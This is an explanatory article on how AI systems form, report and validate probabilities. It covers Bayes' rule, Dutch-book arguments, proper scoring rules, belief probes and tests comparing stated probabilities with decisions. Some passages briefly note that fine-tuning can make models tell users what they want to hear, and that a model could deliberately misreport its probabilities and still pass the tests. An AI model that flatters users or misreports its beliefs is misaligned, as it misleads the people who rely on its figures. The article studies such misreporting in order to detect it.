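# How AI systems assign probabilities: specifying, eliciting and validating machine uncertainty

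## What must be specified before a machine can assign a probability

A system assigns a probability by attaching a number between 0 and 1 to an event, given stated information. Many AI systems need to do this. A diagnostic program must use symptoms and test results to weigh one disease against another. A delivery robot must judge from its sensor signals whether a person is in its way. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, may have to report how likely its own answer is to be right.

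An agent needs numerical probabilities because acting as though the likeliest hypothesis were true can lead to poor decisions. Poole and Mackworth use the example of a seat belt in *9.1 Probability*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent that assumes there will be no accident doesn't put on the belt, and one that assumes there will be an accident stays at home, so neither ever wears it. The sensible choice depends on how probable an accident is, how much the belt helps and how much of a nuisance it is.

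### The axioms and what they leave open

The mathematics of probability rests on axioms that the Soviet mathematician A. N. Kolmogorov published in 1933. For a finite number of events the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three:

1. No event has a probability below 0.
2. The event that covers every possible outcome has probability 1.
3. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

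The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is defined as P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above 0.

These rules let us calculate new probabilities from ones we already have. For example, if rain has probability 0.3, no rain has 0.7. But the rules rarely provide the first number. *Probability and Induction* (Psillos and Stergiou, 2024) points out that infinitely many assignments for a single die satisfy the axioms, and only one of them describes a fair die. A program that gave 0.9 to the six and 0.02 to each other face would break no rule. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) states the same conditions and adds, "No other constraints restrict the probability assignment." The manual was written for analysts who interview human experts, who already have judgments of their own. For a machine, somebody has to supply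 what the axioms omit.

### Five things to fix

A procedure that a machine can run must specify the event, the information it may use, the computation, the form of the output and its intended use. The closest published model is the "probability contract", devised for testing AI models (Chen and Li, 2026, *Probability Contracts*). The contract ties each reported probability to an event, a body of evidence, a mapping from the output to the event, and the relations that several reports should satisfy. Chen and Li then score the decisions that follow from the reports, using a declared penalty for errors. The contract leaves the computation open because it is meant to compare different models on one target. Whoever builds a particular machine must specify the computation too.

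The event must be defined precisely, because nobody can check a probability attached to a vague description. Stael von Holstein and Matheson use a clairvoyance test, which asks whether a clairvoyant could give the value without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know the kind of wheat, the quantity, the date, the exchange, and whether the buying or selling price is meant. A definition that passes is the closing price of 10,000 bushels on a named day at a named exchange. In draft guidance, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) similarly asks its assessors to agree with decision-makers on a question that would have a precise answer if enough information were available.

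An operational definition goes further by giving a series of steps that someone can carry out, the last of which produces the value. Entropic Thoughts' *What Is Probability?*, a summary of the work of the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, uses the claim that over 130 people will attend next week's lecture. Someone could measure attendance by questioning everybody at the door, by photographing the hall at the 40-minute mark and counting heads, or by feeling which seats are still warm two minutes after the end. These procedures may give different totals, so the claim may be true under one and false under another. The claim "The model will behave safely" is much less well defined than the claim about the lecture.

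The system's information matters as much, because the same event can properly have different probabilities for systems that know different things. De Finetti imagined an urn of 100 balls, white and red in unknown proportion. Someone with no reason to favour either colour gives a white ball 50%. Someone who has the record of 1,000 earlier draws gives a different figure, and neither is mistaken. Poole and Mackworth add that a system must condition on everything it has observed, not just a selection, and that when a sensor is noisy, the evidence is the signal received, not the object it suggests. A robot that detects a person, for example, may be wrong that someone is there but is unlikely to be wrong about which signal it received.

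A specification must also state that its list of evidence is complete. One of Chen and Li's test requests includes the sentence "All unlisted evidence is absent." Without such a clause, a system might treat the lack of a second sensor reading as a clue, which would not be obviously wrong.

### The computation in a worked case

Chen and Li open their paper with an example in which four groups hold 67, 85, 9 and 79 objects, 240 in all. Someone draws one object, with every object equally likely, and a sensor produces a reading. That reading has probability 1/2 if the object comes from group 1, 9/10 for group 2, 1 for group 3 and 1/2 for group 4. The event A is that the object belongs to group 1 or group 2.

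The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is its prior. For group 1 the prior is 67/240, or about 0.279. The probability of the evidence under a hypothesis is the likelihood, here 1/2 for group 1. The four likelihoods add up to 2.9, and nothing is amiss in that, since each belongs to a different supposition about where the object came from. The probability of the hypothesis after the evidence is the posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the three. For a hypothesis h and evidence e:

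P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which P(h and e) equals both P(h | e) × P(e) and P(e | h) × P(h). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(e) gives the rule. P(e) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses. Every prior here has the same denominator, 240, which cancels, so the counts can be used in place of the priors.

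| Group | Objects | Prior | Likelihood of the reading | Objects × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 0.279 | 1/2 | 33.5 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 85 | 0.354 | 9/10 | 76.5 | 0.483 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.038 | 1 | 9 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 79 | 0.329 | 1/2 | 39.5 | 0.249 |
| Total | 240 | 1 | | 158.5 | 1 |

The object cannot be in both group 1 and group 2, so by the third axiom, we can add their posteriors. The probability of A is (33.5 + 76.5) / 158.5 = 110/158.5 = 220/317, about 0.694. Before the reading it was 152/240, about 0.633, so the reading raised it only a little. An object from group 3 always produces this reading, but the group's posterior is below 6% because it holds so few objects. A system that concluded "group 3" from the reading would have confused the likelihood with the posterior.

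If the draw instead first picks a group, with all four equally likely, and then an object within it, the probability of A depends only on the likelihoods, not the counts, and becomes 1.4/2.9, or about 0.483. Both this answer and the earlier one obey the axioms. They differ only because the sampling rule differs, so a request that left the rule out would have no single right answer.

Chen and Li compute such posteriors in exact fractions, repeat the calculation in a separately written program that works to 70 digits, and include a case only if the two results agree to within 10⁻¹⁵. The posterior is exact because they have fully specified a very small problem. When a language model receives the same table, nobody has written down the steps it should follow. Its developers chose a training procedure, training set the weights, and the weights determine the calculation, which need not be Bayes'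 rule. For example, one commercial model gave this event a probability of 0.84 or 0.97, depending on the format of the request.

### The output and its use

A machine could report the result as a fraction, a rounded percentage, one entry in a distribution over the four groups, or a range. The recipient has to know which event each number refers to, and this is easy to get wrong with language models. As Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, a language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The probability that "David" follows the question "Who directed Fight Club?" is about a piece of text. Someone must add a rule, called a readout, before it can count as the probability that David Fincher directed the film. Chen and Li accept a field labelled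 "confidence" as the probability of an event only if its documented meaning supports that. The specification should also cover rounding. In their main test, Chen and Li rejected 57 responses from the commercial model because the probabilities, though they summed to within 0.01 of 1, were not close enough to pass. They consider this pattern consistent with rounding.

How accurate a probability must be depends on how it will be used. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and deferral (passing the case to a person or a safe default) has a loss of 0.10. The machine should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 minus the deferral loss, which is 0.90 here. If it assigns "yes, A" a probability of 220/317, about 0.694, answering has an expected loss of about 0.306, so it should defer. If the deferral loss is 0.40, the threshold falls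 to 0.60 and it should answer. An error of 0.05 in the probability would change neither decision. But if the deferral loss is 0.30, the threshold is 0.70, and an overestimate of less than 0.01 is enough to turn a deferral into an answer.

A claim that a machine's probabilities are good is incomplete without a stated use. Validation means gathering evidence that a procedure's outputs are good enough for that use. Some of this evidence may concern coherence, which means that a system's probabilities for related events obey the laws of probability. Some may concern calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen.

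### Frequency and degree of belief

The worked case mixes two senses of "probability". The share of objects in group 1, 67 of 240, is a proportion that anyone could confirm by counting. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) separates the two senses with a medical example. The statement that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis is true or false, depending on how many of them have it. But Eric, a patient with jaundice, either has hepatitis or does not, so a probability of 0.8 that he has it is a degree of belief, relative to what the doctor knows. Psillos and Stergiou borrow a clearer example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, in which you know that a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, but not which. Relative to your evidence, the probability of heads is 1/2, but as a physical fact about the coin it is 0 or 1. If you glimpse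 a head on one side, the probability relative to your evidence becomes 1, while the physical probability stays the same.

Bacchus and colleagues observe that, strictly, the only necessary relationship between frequencies and degrees of belief is that both obey the probability axioms. People usually go further and, if 80% of Eric's group has some property, give Eric an 80% probability of having it. But Eric belongs to many groups whose statistics can conflict, so a machine needs a rule for choosing among them or combining them. In the worked case, the sampling rule is enough because it makes the chance of drawing from a group equal to the group's share of the objects. Most real cases have no sampling rule. De Finetti accordingly treated past frequencies as a guide to a probability, not as its definition. An AI system that acts on single cases needs degrees of belief in this sense, as numbers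 relative to its information, whether or not the machine can be said to believe anything.

### Forming a probability and eliciting one

The stated evidence supports a probability of 220/317, but a system given that evidence may form a different probability, or none. Elicitation is a further step, in which someone outside the system obtains its probability for an event through a question, a bet or a scored forecast. The distinction between forming a probability and eliciting it hardly matters for a program that applies Bayes' rule and prints the result, because anyone can trace the printed number back to the formula. It does matter for people. Stael von Holstein and Matheson warn that subjects often give responses that misstate their underlying judgment, knowingly or not, and much of their manual is about how an interviewer can detect and correct this.

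Eliciting a probability from a language model is harder still, because it is not clear what the number should match. Keeling and Street describe several techniques in use. An experimenter can ask the model for a percentage, ask it 100 times who directed Fight Club and count how often it answers "David Fincher", or present "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and look up the probability of the token "True". These techniques may give different results. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but they call the present evidence inconclusive and argue that the techniques might fail to track such states even if they exist. Good calibration would not settle the matter, since a model could imitate the way a well-calibrated person talks.

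Researchers can still test whether a model acts on the probability it reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) distinguishes the subjective probability that drives a model's choices from the reported one, and derives a condition for the two to be the same: given the reported probability, the model's action should carry no further information about what is true. Suppose a model reports a 70% probability of illness for each of 200 patients and recommends treatment for half of them. If that half turn out to be ill more often than the rest, something beyond the reported 70% guided the recommendations, and the report cannot have been the model's whole belief.

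Results from such comparisons vary with the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a latent belief from a large number of a model's responses and measures how much of its predictive performance a single stated probability can recover. The share is over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones, which is encouraging for anyone who would like to simply ask a model for its probability. But no one has observed the latent belief directly, so the 90% measures how well a stated probability substitutes for a fuller estimate that is also based on the model's outputs.

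## Bets, scoring rules and choices as evidence of what a system believes

Philosophers looked for ways to measure a person's real degrees of belief long before anyone tried to measure a machine's. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, and de Finetti, about a decade later, tied degrees of belief to action. On their view, someone who is 70% sure of rain would treat 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Statisticians later developed scoring rules, which grade a forecast by how close it comes to what happens, so that a forecaster can be paid according to the grade. Bets and scores draw out honest answers only from a forecaster who wants the payment, and a language model may not want it.

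### The price of a bet

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the betting definition in which your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Because the same price applies whether you buy or sell, you gain nothing by naming a low one as a buyer or a high one as a seller. For bets of other sizes, the measure is the betting quotient, which is the amount you lose if the bet fails divided by the total stake. If you pay $7 for a ticket that returns $10, your betting quotient is 0.7.

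The definition requires exactly one such price, but you might refuse to bet at all, or buy at 0.6 and sell only at 0.8. The bet can also change the belief, since high stakes on "I will sleep well tonight" may keep you awake. And some events would make the prize worthless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.

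Ramsey thought the betting method sound but limited, and he worked out a more general one that uses preferences in place of money. He starts with a proposition that the agent considers as likely as not and doesn't care about in itself, such as the fall of a coin. The agent's choices among gambles on the coin then fix a scale of utility, a measure of how much the agent values each outcome. To find the agent's degree of belief in some claim X, we look for an outcome A that the agent finds exactly as good as a gamble that gives B if X is true and C if X is false. Writing u for utility, this means that u(A) = P(X) × u(B) + (1 − P(X)) × u(C), and so:

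P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

If gamble A yields outcome B when X is true and outcome C otherwise, and an agent values C at 0, B at 10 and A at 7, then its degree of belief in X is 0.7. This method doesn't require money, but it requires an agent with a rich and orderly set of preferences. It would yield no degrees of belief for an imagined Zen monk who forms beliefs but wants nothing.

### The sure-loss argument, premise by premise

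Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. These add up to 1.3, but the probability axioms require them to add up to 1. A bookmaker sells the agent one ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if the claim is true, and another for $0.60 that pays $1 if the claim is false.

| | Ticket on the claim | Ticket on the negation | Agent's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | +$0.30 | −$0.60 | −$0.30 |
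| Claim false | −$0.70 | +$0.40 | −$0.30 |

The agent loses 30 cents either way, though each ticket looked fair at the agent's own price. The bookmaker didn't need to know anything about the claim. If the figures had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets instead of selling them. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they use it to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the probability axioms. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

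1. An agent with degree of belief q in a claim finds it acceptable to buy or to sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.
2. If the agent finds each of several bets acceptable, it finds them acceptable together.
3. If the agent's betting quotients break the axioms, some set of bets at those quotients loses money whatever happens.
4. If the betting quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients does so.
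5. It is irrational to be open to a sure loss that one could have avoided.

Steps 3 and 4 are theorems. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved step 4 in 1955. The argument needs step 4 because obeying the axioms would have little point if people who obeyed them were still open to a sure loss. The other steps are assumptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects objections to all of them.

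Step 1 treats money as a measure of value. But a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a billionaire, so the price each will pay for a bet reflects need as well as belief. De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, but Ramsey had already pointed out that people may not bother with small bets. We could state the prizes in utility instead, which solves the problem in theory, but in practice no one can pay out a bet in utility.

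The agent can also decline to bet, in which case it loses nothing by having incoherent figures. It can even profit from them. If the bookmaker buys the same two tickets from the agent for $1.30, the agent will have to pay out $1 on one of them and is certain to keep 30 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees the agent a profit a "Czech book". He shows how to repair the argument by assuming that the agent accepts bets that are better than fair as well as those that are exactly fair.

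Step 2 fails for a traveller with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. The traveller might risk $2 on either of two bets for the chance to buy a magazine, but not on both, because losing both would mean walking home. Step 5 is hardest to accept when an agent knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood without knowing which. A degree of belief of one half seems reasonable, but if the statement is a logical truth, any degree of belief below 1 exposes the agent to a sure loss.

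Ramsey's remarks suggest a reading that depends less on bookmakers. One of the two tickets is bound to pay, so together they amount to a certain dollar. The agent would presumably give only $1 for a certain dollar, yet it prices the tickets at $1.30 when they are offered separately. Its choice depends, in Ramsey's words, on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Refusing to bet doesn't remove the inconsistency, which is in how the agent values the tickets. This seems the most defensible version of the argument, but it doesn't show that incoherent beliefs are irrational in an agent that never uses them to value options.

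*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) attributes a related argument about changes of belief to the philosopher David Lewis. Its bets are made at different times, and its conclusion is that an agent should plan to update by conditioning on new evidence, as in the worked example of the four groups of objects.

### Scoring rules and honest reports

Unlike a bet, a scoring rule needs no opponent. The forecaster announces a probability x for an event, and the rule assigns a penalty based on x and whether the event happens. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950. It codes the outcome as 1 or 0 and squares the difference between outcome and forecast, so the penalty is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't.

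A forecaster who holds probability p and announces x expects the following penalty:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain x, so the announcement can't change it. The term (x − p)² is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise. Announcing one's real probability is therefore the only way to minimise the expected penalty. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) works through a case where p is 0.6. A forecaster who honestly announces 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24. Announcing 0.65 instead raises the expected penalty by (0.65 − 0.6)², to 0.2425.

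Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between outcome and forecast, rather than its square. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 then expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6, 0.47 for reporting 0.65, and 0.40 for reporting 1. Under this rule, anyone whose probability is above one half minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 1.

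In their 2005 report *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which became a standard paper in 2007, Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. A rule that gave every forecast the same penalty would be proper but useless. Most results about honesty, including the theorem below, need strictly proper rules, which Predd and colleagues call "proper".

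There are infinitely many such rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy described their general form for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and in 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. For a yes/no event, take any smooth function φ that curves upwards everywhere between 0 and 1. With i standing for the outcome, 1 or 0, and φ′ for the slope of φ, the penalty is:

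s(i, x) = −φ(x) − φ′(x)(i − x)

This penalty is the height at i of the tangent to the curve at x, with its sign reversed. The expected penalty for someone who holds probability p is the height of the same tangent at p, also with its sign reversed. Because the curve bends upwards, every tangent lies below it except at the point of contact. The tangent at p therefore has the greatest height at p, so the expected penalty is lowest when x is p. Choosing φ(x) = x² − x gives the Brier rule.

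Another choice of φ gives the logarithmic rule, whose penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The two rules treat rare events very differently. In any single case, the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are 0.980 and 0.998, while the logarithmic penalties are about 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of 0 for an event that happens incurs an infinite logarithmic penalty.

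### Why an incoherent forecast always loses to some coherent one

Scoring rules also supply an argument for coherence without betting. The agent that gave 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation gets a total Brier penalty of 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. A coherent agent that gives 0.55 and 0.45 gets 0.405 and 0.605, so its penalty is lower in both cases.

| | Forecast 0.7 and 0.6 | Forecast 0.55 and 0.45 |
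|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |
| Claim false | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent forecast (0.55, 0.45) has a Brier penalty 0.045 lower than (0.7, 0.6), whether the claim is true or false. We can see why by plotting each pair of probabilities as a point on a plane. Coherent pairs lie on the line from (1, 0), where the claim is certain, to (0, 1), where its negation is certain. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the end of the line that matches the outcome. The nearest point on the line to (0.7, 0.6) is (0.55, 0.45), and the step between them meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, taking that step reduces the squared distance to both ends by the step's own squared length, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

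Predd and colleagues prove that the same holds for any finite list of events and any continuous, strictly proper rule, provided that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties on the separate events. For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible circumstance, while no other forecast matches or beats a coherent one in every circumstance. Their proof follows the same plan as the picture but replaces squared distance with a more general measure, the Bregman divergence. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reaches similar results under conditions much weaker than the requirement that penalties add up.

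The theorem does not show that coherent forecasts are accurate. A forecaster who gives the claim 0.05 and its negation 0.95 is coherent, but if the claim is true the penalty is 1.805, four times that of the incoherent agent. The move to 0.55 and 0.45 also uses no new information about the claim. It subtracts the same amount from both figures, even though one may have been well founded and the other a mistake.

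### What carries over to machines

The dominance theorem applies unchanged to a machine's output because it is about lists of numbers. The machine doesn't need to want a low penalty, since an operator who relies on the numbers has reason enough to prefer a forecast that is closer to the truth in every case.

The argument that scoring rules encourage honest reporting depends on the forecaster trying to get a better score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can offer a language model bets, or promise to pay it according to its Brier score, but it can't receive the payment, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it had a bank account. Their claim that language models do no long-term planning and have no robust way of acting on the world has dated quickly, because developers now run models as agents that carry out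 long tasks. However, observing more of a model's behaviour does not tell us what it wants, which we need to know to infer its beliefs from its bets.

Training does not solve the problem, although developers do use scoring rules as training losses, which are penalties that an optimisation procedure reduces by adjusting the model's weights. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish between prediction, where a proper rule encourages a forecaster to be careful and honest, and estimation, where it serves as a loss function for fitting a model to data. The algebra is the same in both, but p is the probability that a paid forecaster holds in the first case and a frequency in the training data in the second. Suppose that 60% of the training cases that a model cannot tell apart are positive. The output with the lowest average Brier penalty on those cases is 0.6, and training will push the output towards it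 without the model ever holding one figure and deciding whether to reveal it.

Later training may change the outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein describe fine-tuning on human ratings as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. A low training loss is thus evidence that the outputs fitted the training data, but only weak evidence that the probability a deployed model writes out is the one that guides its choices.

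Choices alone can't show what a system believes, because they depend on both its beliefs and its preferences. Suppose a medical model is indifferent between treating a patient and not treating them. This could be because it assigns the illness a 50% probability and counts a missed illness as being as bad as a needless treatment, or because it assigns the illness a 10% probability and counts a missed illness as nine times as bad.

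### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for an internal representation of truth. This is a pattern in the numbers the model computes that marks a sentence as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. Researchers can inspect and alter every one of these numbers and restart the model from the same state as often as they like, whereas brain scans reveal a person's thoughts only imprecisely. A common tool is a probe, a separate small model that receives the internal numbers but not the text and tries to recover this marking.

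Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even if all it does is predict the next word. In their view, critics who deny this confuse a system's goal with the way it reaches that goal. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A text predictor might do so too. Whether any given model does is an open question, and they set four requirements for answering yes, each of which a model can meet more or less fully.

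The representation must be accurate on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to know it. But accuracy alone is a poor guide, because other properties coincide with truth on such questions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the tests of probes that had scored over 80% on simple facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had apparently picked up something other than truth.

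The degrees of belief must also be coherent, which means that they obey the axioms of probability, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". We can check this without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of even and odd should add up to 1. Again, this test is not enough by itself, because degrees of belief that track what most Westerners believe, rather than what is true, may be almost as coherent.

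Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. We can only check a method's accuracy on settled questions, but we mostly want a machine's probabilities for unsettled ones, and uniformity would let us carry the method over. The evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein report is mildly unfavourable, since Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the pattern for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

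The last requirement is that the model uses the representation, which researchers can test by changing it. They might shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false, then ask what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation. Such tests are hard to generalise because a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs but act on them differently.

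### Testing reports against choices

Use can also be tested from a model's answers alone, so the test works on commercial models whose internals are closed. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Khurram Yamin and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, presents its method as a way to apply that criterion. An experimenter shows the model a case and asks for a probability, then shows it the same case in a fresh conversation and asks for a decision. The separation matters because, in studies of people, stating a belief can influence the choice that follows.

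The approach covers any agent that tends to choose options with higher expected utility, even if it chooses with some randomness or balances expected utility against staying close to a default habit. If such an agent's reported probability is its real one, two conditions must hold.

One is the condition described earlier, that once we know the report, the action gives no further information about the outcome. A patient's record can affect such an agent's choice only through the belief the agent forms from it. When the agent holds the same belief about several patients, any differences in its choices among them are noise and don't help identify who is ill. This holds whatever the agent's utilities are, so the experimenter needn't know them.

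The other condition is that choices shift consistently with the reported probability. Each action has one value when the patient is ill and another when the patient is well. As the reported probability of illness rises, the first value minus the second, averaged over the model's choices, must not fall, and it must rise whenever the mix of choices changes. Rather than assuming the values, Yamin and colleagues sort the reports into five groups from low to high, record how often the model took each action in each group, and search by computer for any values that would make the average rise from group to group. If the search fails, no set of values could explain the pattern. With only two actions, the condition means that the share of "ill" diagnoses never reverses direction as the reported probability rises.

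The experiments used four diagnostic tasks. Two used real records, one for heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two used probability models that a paediatric expert had built for children with fever and for crying infants. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The models tested were GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, none of which is still at the frontier. For each case, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

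For all 16 combinations of model and task, the strict statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the model's action carried no information about the illness beyond the reported probability. To measure how much the action added, Yamin and colleagues predicted the illness from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the action together, and calculated how far the squared error fell.

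| Model | Fall in error, heart disease | Average fall, four tasks (95% interval) | Average monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.074 |

A positive margin in the last column means choices moved steadily with the reports. Nine of the 16 combinations had margins clearly above zero, six were compatible with zero, and one, Llama on fever, was clearly negative. So the reports usually agreed in direction with the choices, but didn't fully account for them.

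Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies between stated probabilities and decisions are small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but the discrepancies vary by task. On heart disease, the decisions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 revealed between 10% and 22% more than their stated probabilities did, while on diabetes they revealed almost nothing more. A doctor who wanted to rely on a model's stated probability would therefore need it tested on the particular task. Adjusting the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies didn't remove the discrepancy, so simple overconfidence can't fully explain it.

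They also told the models that a squared-error penalty would apply to their answers. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, this changed the reported probabilities about as much as repeating the question did. Llama's changed considerably more. A model whose answers stay the same may already be reporting its real probability, or it may not be optimizing its score.

A model can fail the test without hiding anything. The method assumes that the model's utilities depend only on the action and the outcome. Suppose a model reports its probabilities honestly but is more willing to diagnose illness in older patients because it considers a missed illness worse for them. If older patients are also ill more often than younger patients with the same reported probability, the model's actions will carry information about illness that its reports don't, and it will fail the test. Yamin and colleagues accept this because,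 without the assumption, some set of preferences could explain any behaviour. They choose to count anything in the decisions that predicts illness as part of the belief.

Passing both conditions would show only that, on the cases tested, the model behaves like some near-rational agent that believes what it reports. The method requires choices to shift with reports because a model that reported random numbers and acted at random would satisfy the condition about information. Even with both conditions, a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport on purpose and still pass.

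Suppose a model halves every probability before reporting it, so it reports a 40% chance of illness when its choices rest on 80%. The halved figures carry the same information as the originals and rise and fall with them, so checking for those two properties would not reveal the halving. The model's choices would not reveal it either, because an agent that believed the halved figures and gave more weight to missing an illness would make the same choices. To detect the error, we would have to know how much weight the model gives to missing an illness, or compare its reports with how many of the patients turned out to be ill.

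## Where a machine's starting probabilities come from

A system can honestly report its probabilities and act on them but still have started from bad ones. In the worked case of the four groups, the counts of objects and the sampling rule supplied the priors. Most problems provide neither, and Bayes' rule can't produce a posterior without a prior. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an established view among Bayesians that rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and updating on evidence, but puts no constraint on the prior. The prior then expresses assumptions that suit only some circumstances. Several proposals try to improve on this with a general rule for choosing the prior, and others get the prior from people or language models.

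### Indifference and maximum entropy

The oldest rule is to assign several alternatives the same probability if you know of no reason to favour one over another. Pierre-Simon Laplace relied on this rule, and John Maynard Keynes later named it the principle of indifference. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you know nothing else, each door gets a probability of 1/3.

But the answer depends on how we describe the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. How probable is it that a cube has a side of at most half a foot?

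| Quantity we are indifferent about | Range | Cubes in question | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0 to 1 foot | up to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Face area | 0 to 1 square foot | up to 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 cubic foot | up to 1/8 | 1/8 |

Every row describes the same cubes, since a cube with half-foot sides has faces of a quarter of a square foot and a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot. But if the side lengths are spread evenly, half the cubes have faces smaller than a quarter of a square foot, so the areas are not spread evenly. We can be indifferent about length or about area, but not both, and if we know nothing else about the cubes, we have no reason to prefer either.

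The physicist Edwin Jaynes replied that we should assign the same probabilities in any two problems where we have the same knowledge. To do this, we list the ways to redescribe a problem without changing what we know about it, then look for an assignment of probabilities that stays the same under all of them. Only some problems have exactly one such assignment.

Physics gives another reason to be cautious about indifference. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If we tell the particles apart, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them, so indifference gives sharing a probability of 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements, and the probability is 2/3. If particles can't share a state, it is 0. Photons follow the count that gives 2/3 and electrons the one that gives 0, while no known particle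 follows the one that gives 1/2. Physicists couldn't have worked out which count applies to which particle from indifference alone.

Jaynes also argued for a more general rule, the principle of maximum entropy, for agents that know something but not enough to determine a single distribution. Under this rule, the agent chooses the distribution with the highest entropy from all those that fit what it knows. The entropy of a distribution with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is larger the more evenly the probability is spread. If the agent has a finite list of alternatives and no other knowledge, the rule gives each alternative the same probability.

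Bacchus and colleagues give an example in which 10% of animals are birds and 20% of birds are black. The agent knows nothing about the colour of other animals, so maximising entropy sets the proportion of black ones at half. The probability that Clyde, an arbitrary animal, is black is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. Most of this figure comes from the assumed half rather than the statistics. The principle also needs a further constraint when there are infinitely many alternatives, because equal probabilities over an endless list cannot add up to 1, and there is no general theory of which constraint to add.

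### Counting possible worlds

The random-worlds method of Bacchus and colleagues applies indifference to whole descriptions of the world. The agent has a knowledge base, a list of everything it knows, which may include statistics, general laws and facts about individuals. A world is one complete way the facts could be for a given number of individuals, in the agent's vocabulary. The method treats all worlds as equally likely and discards those that conflict with the knowledge base. The degree of belief in a claim is the share of the remaining worlds in which it is true:

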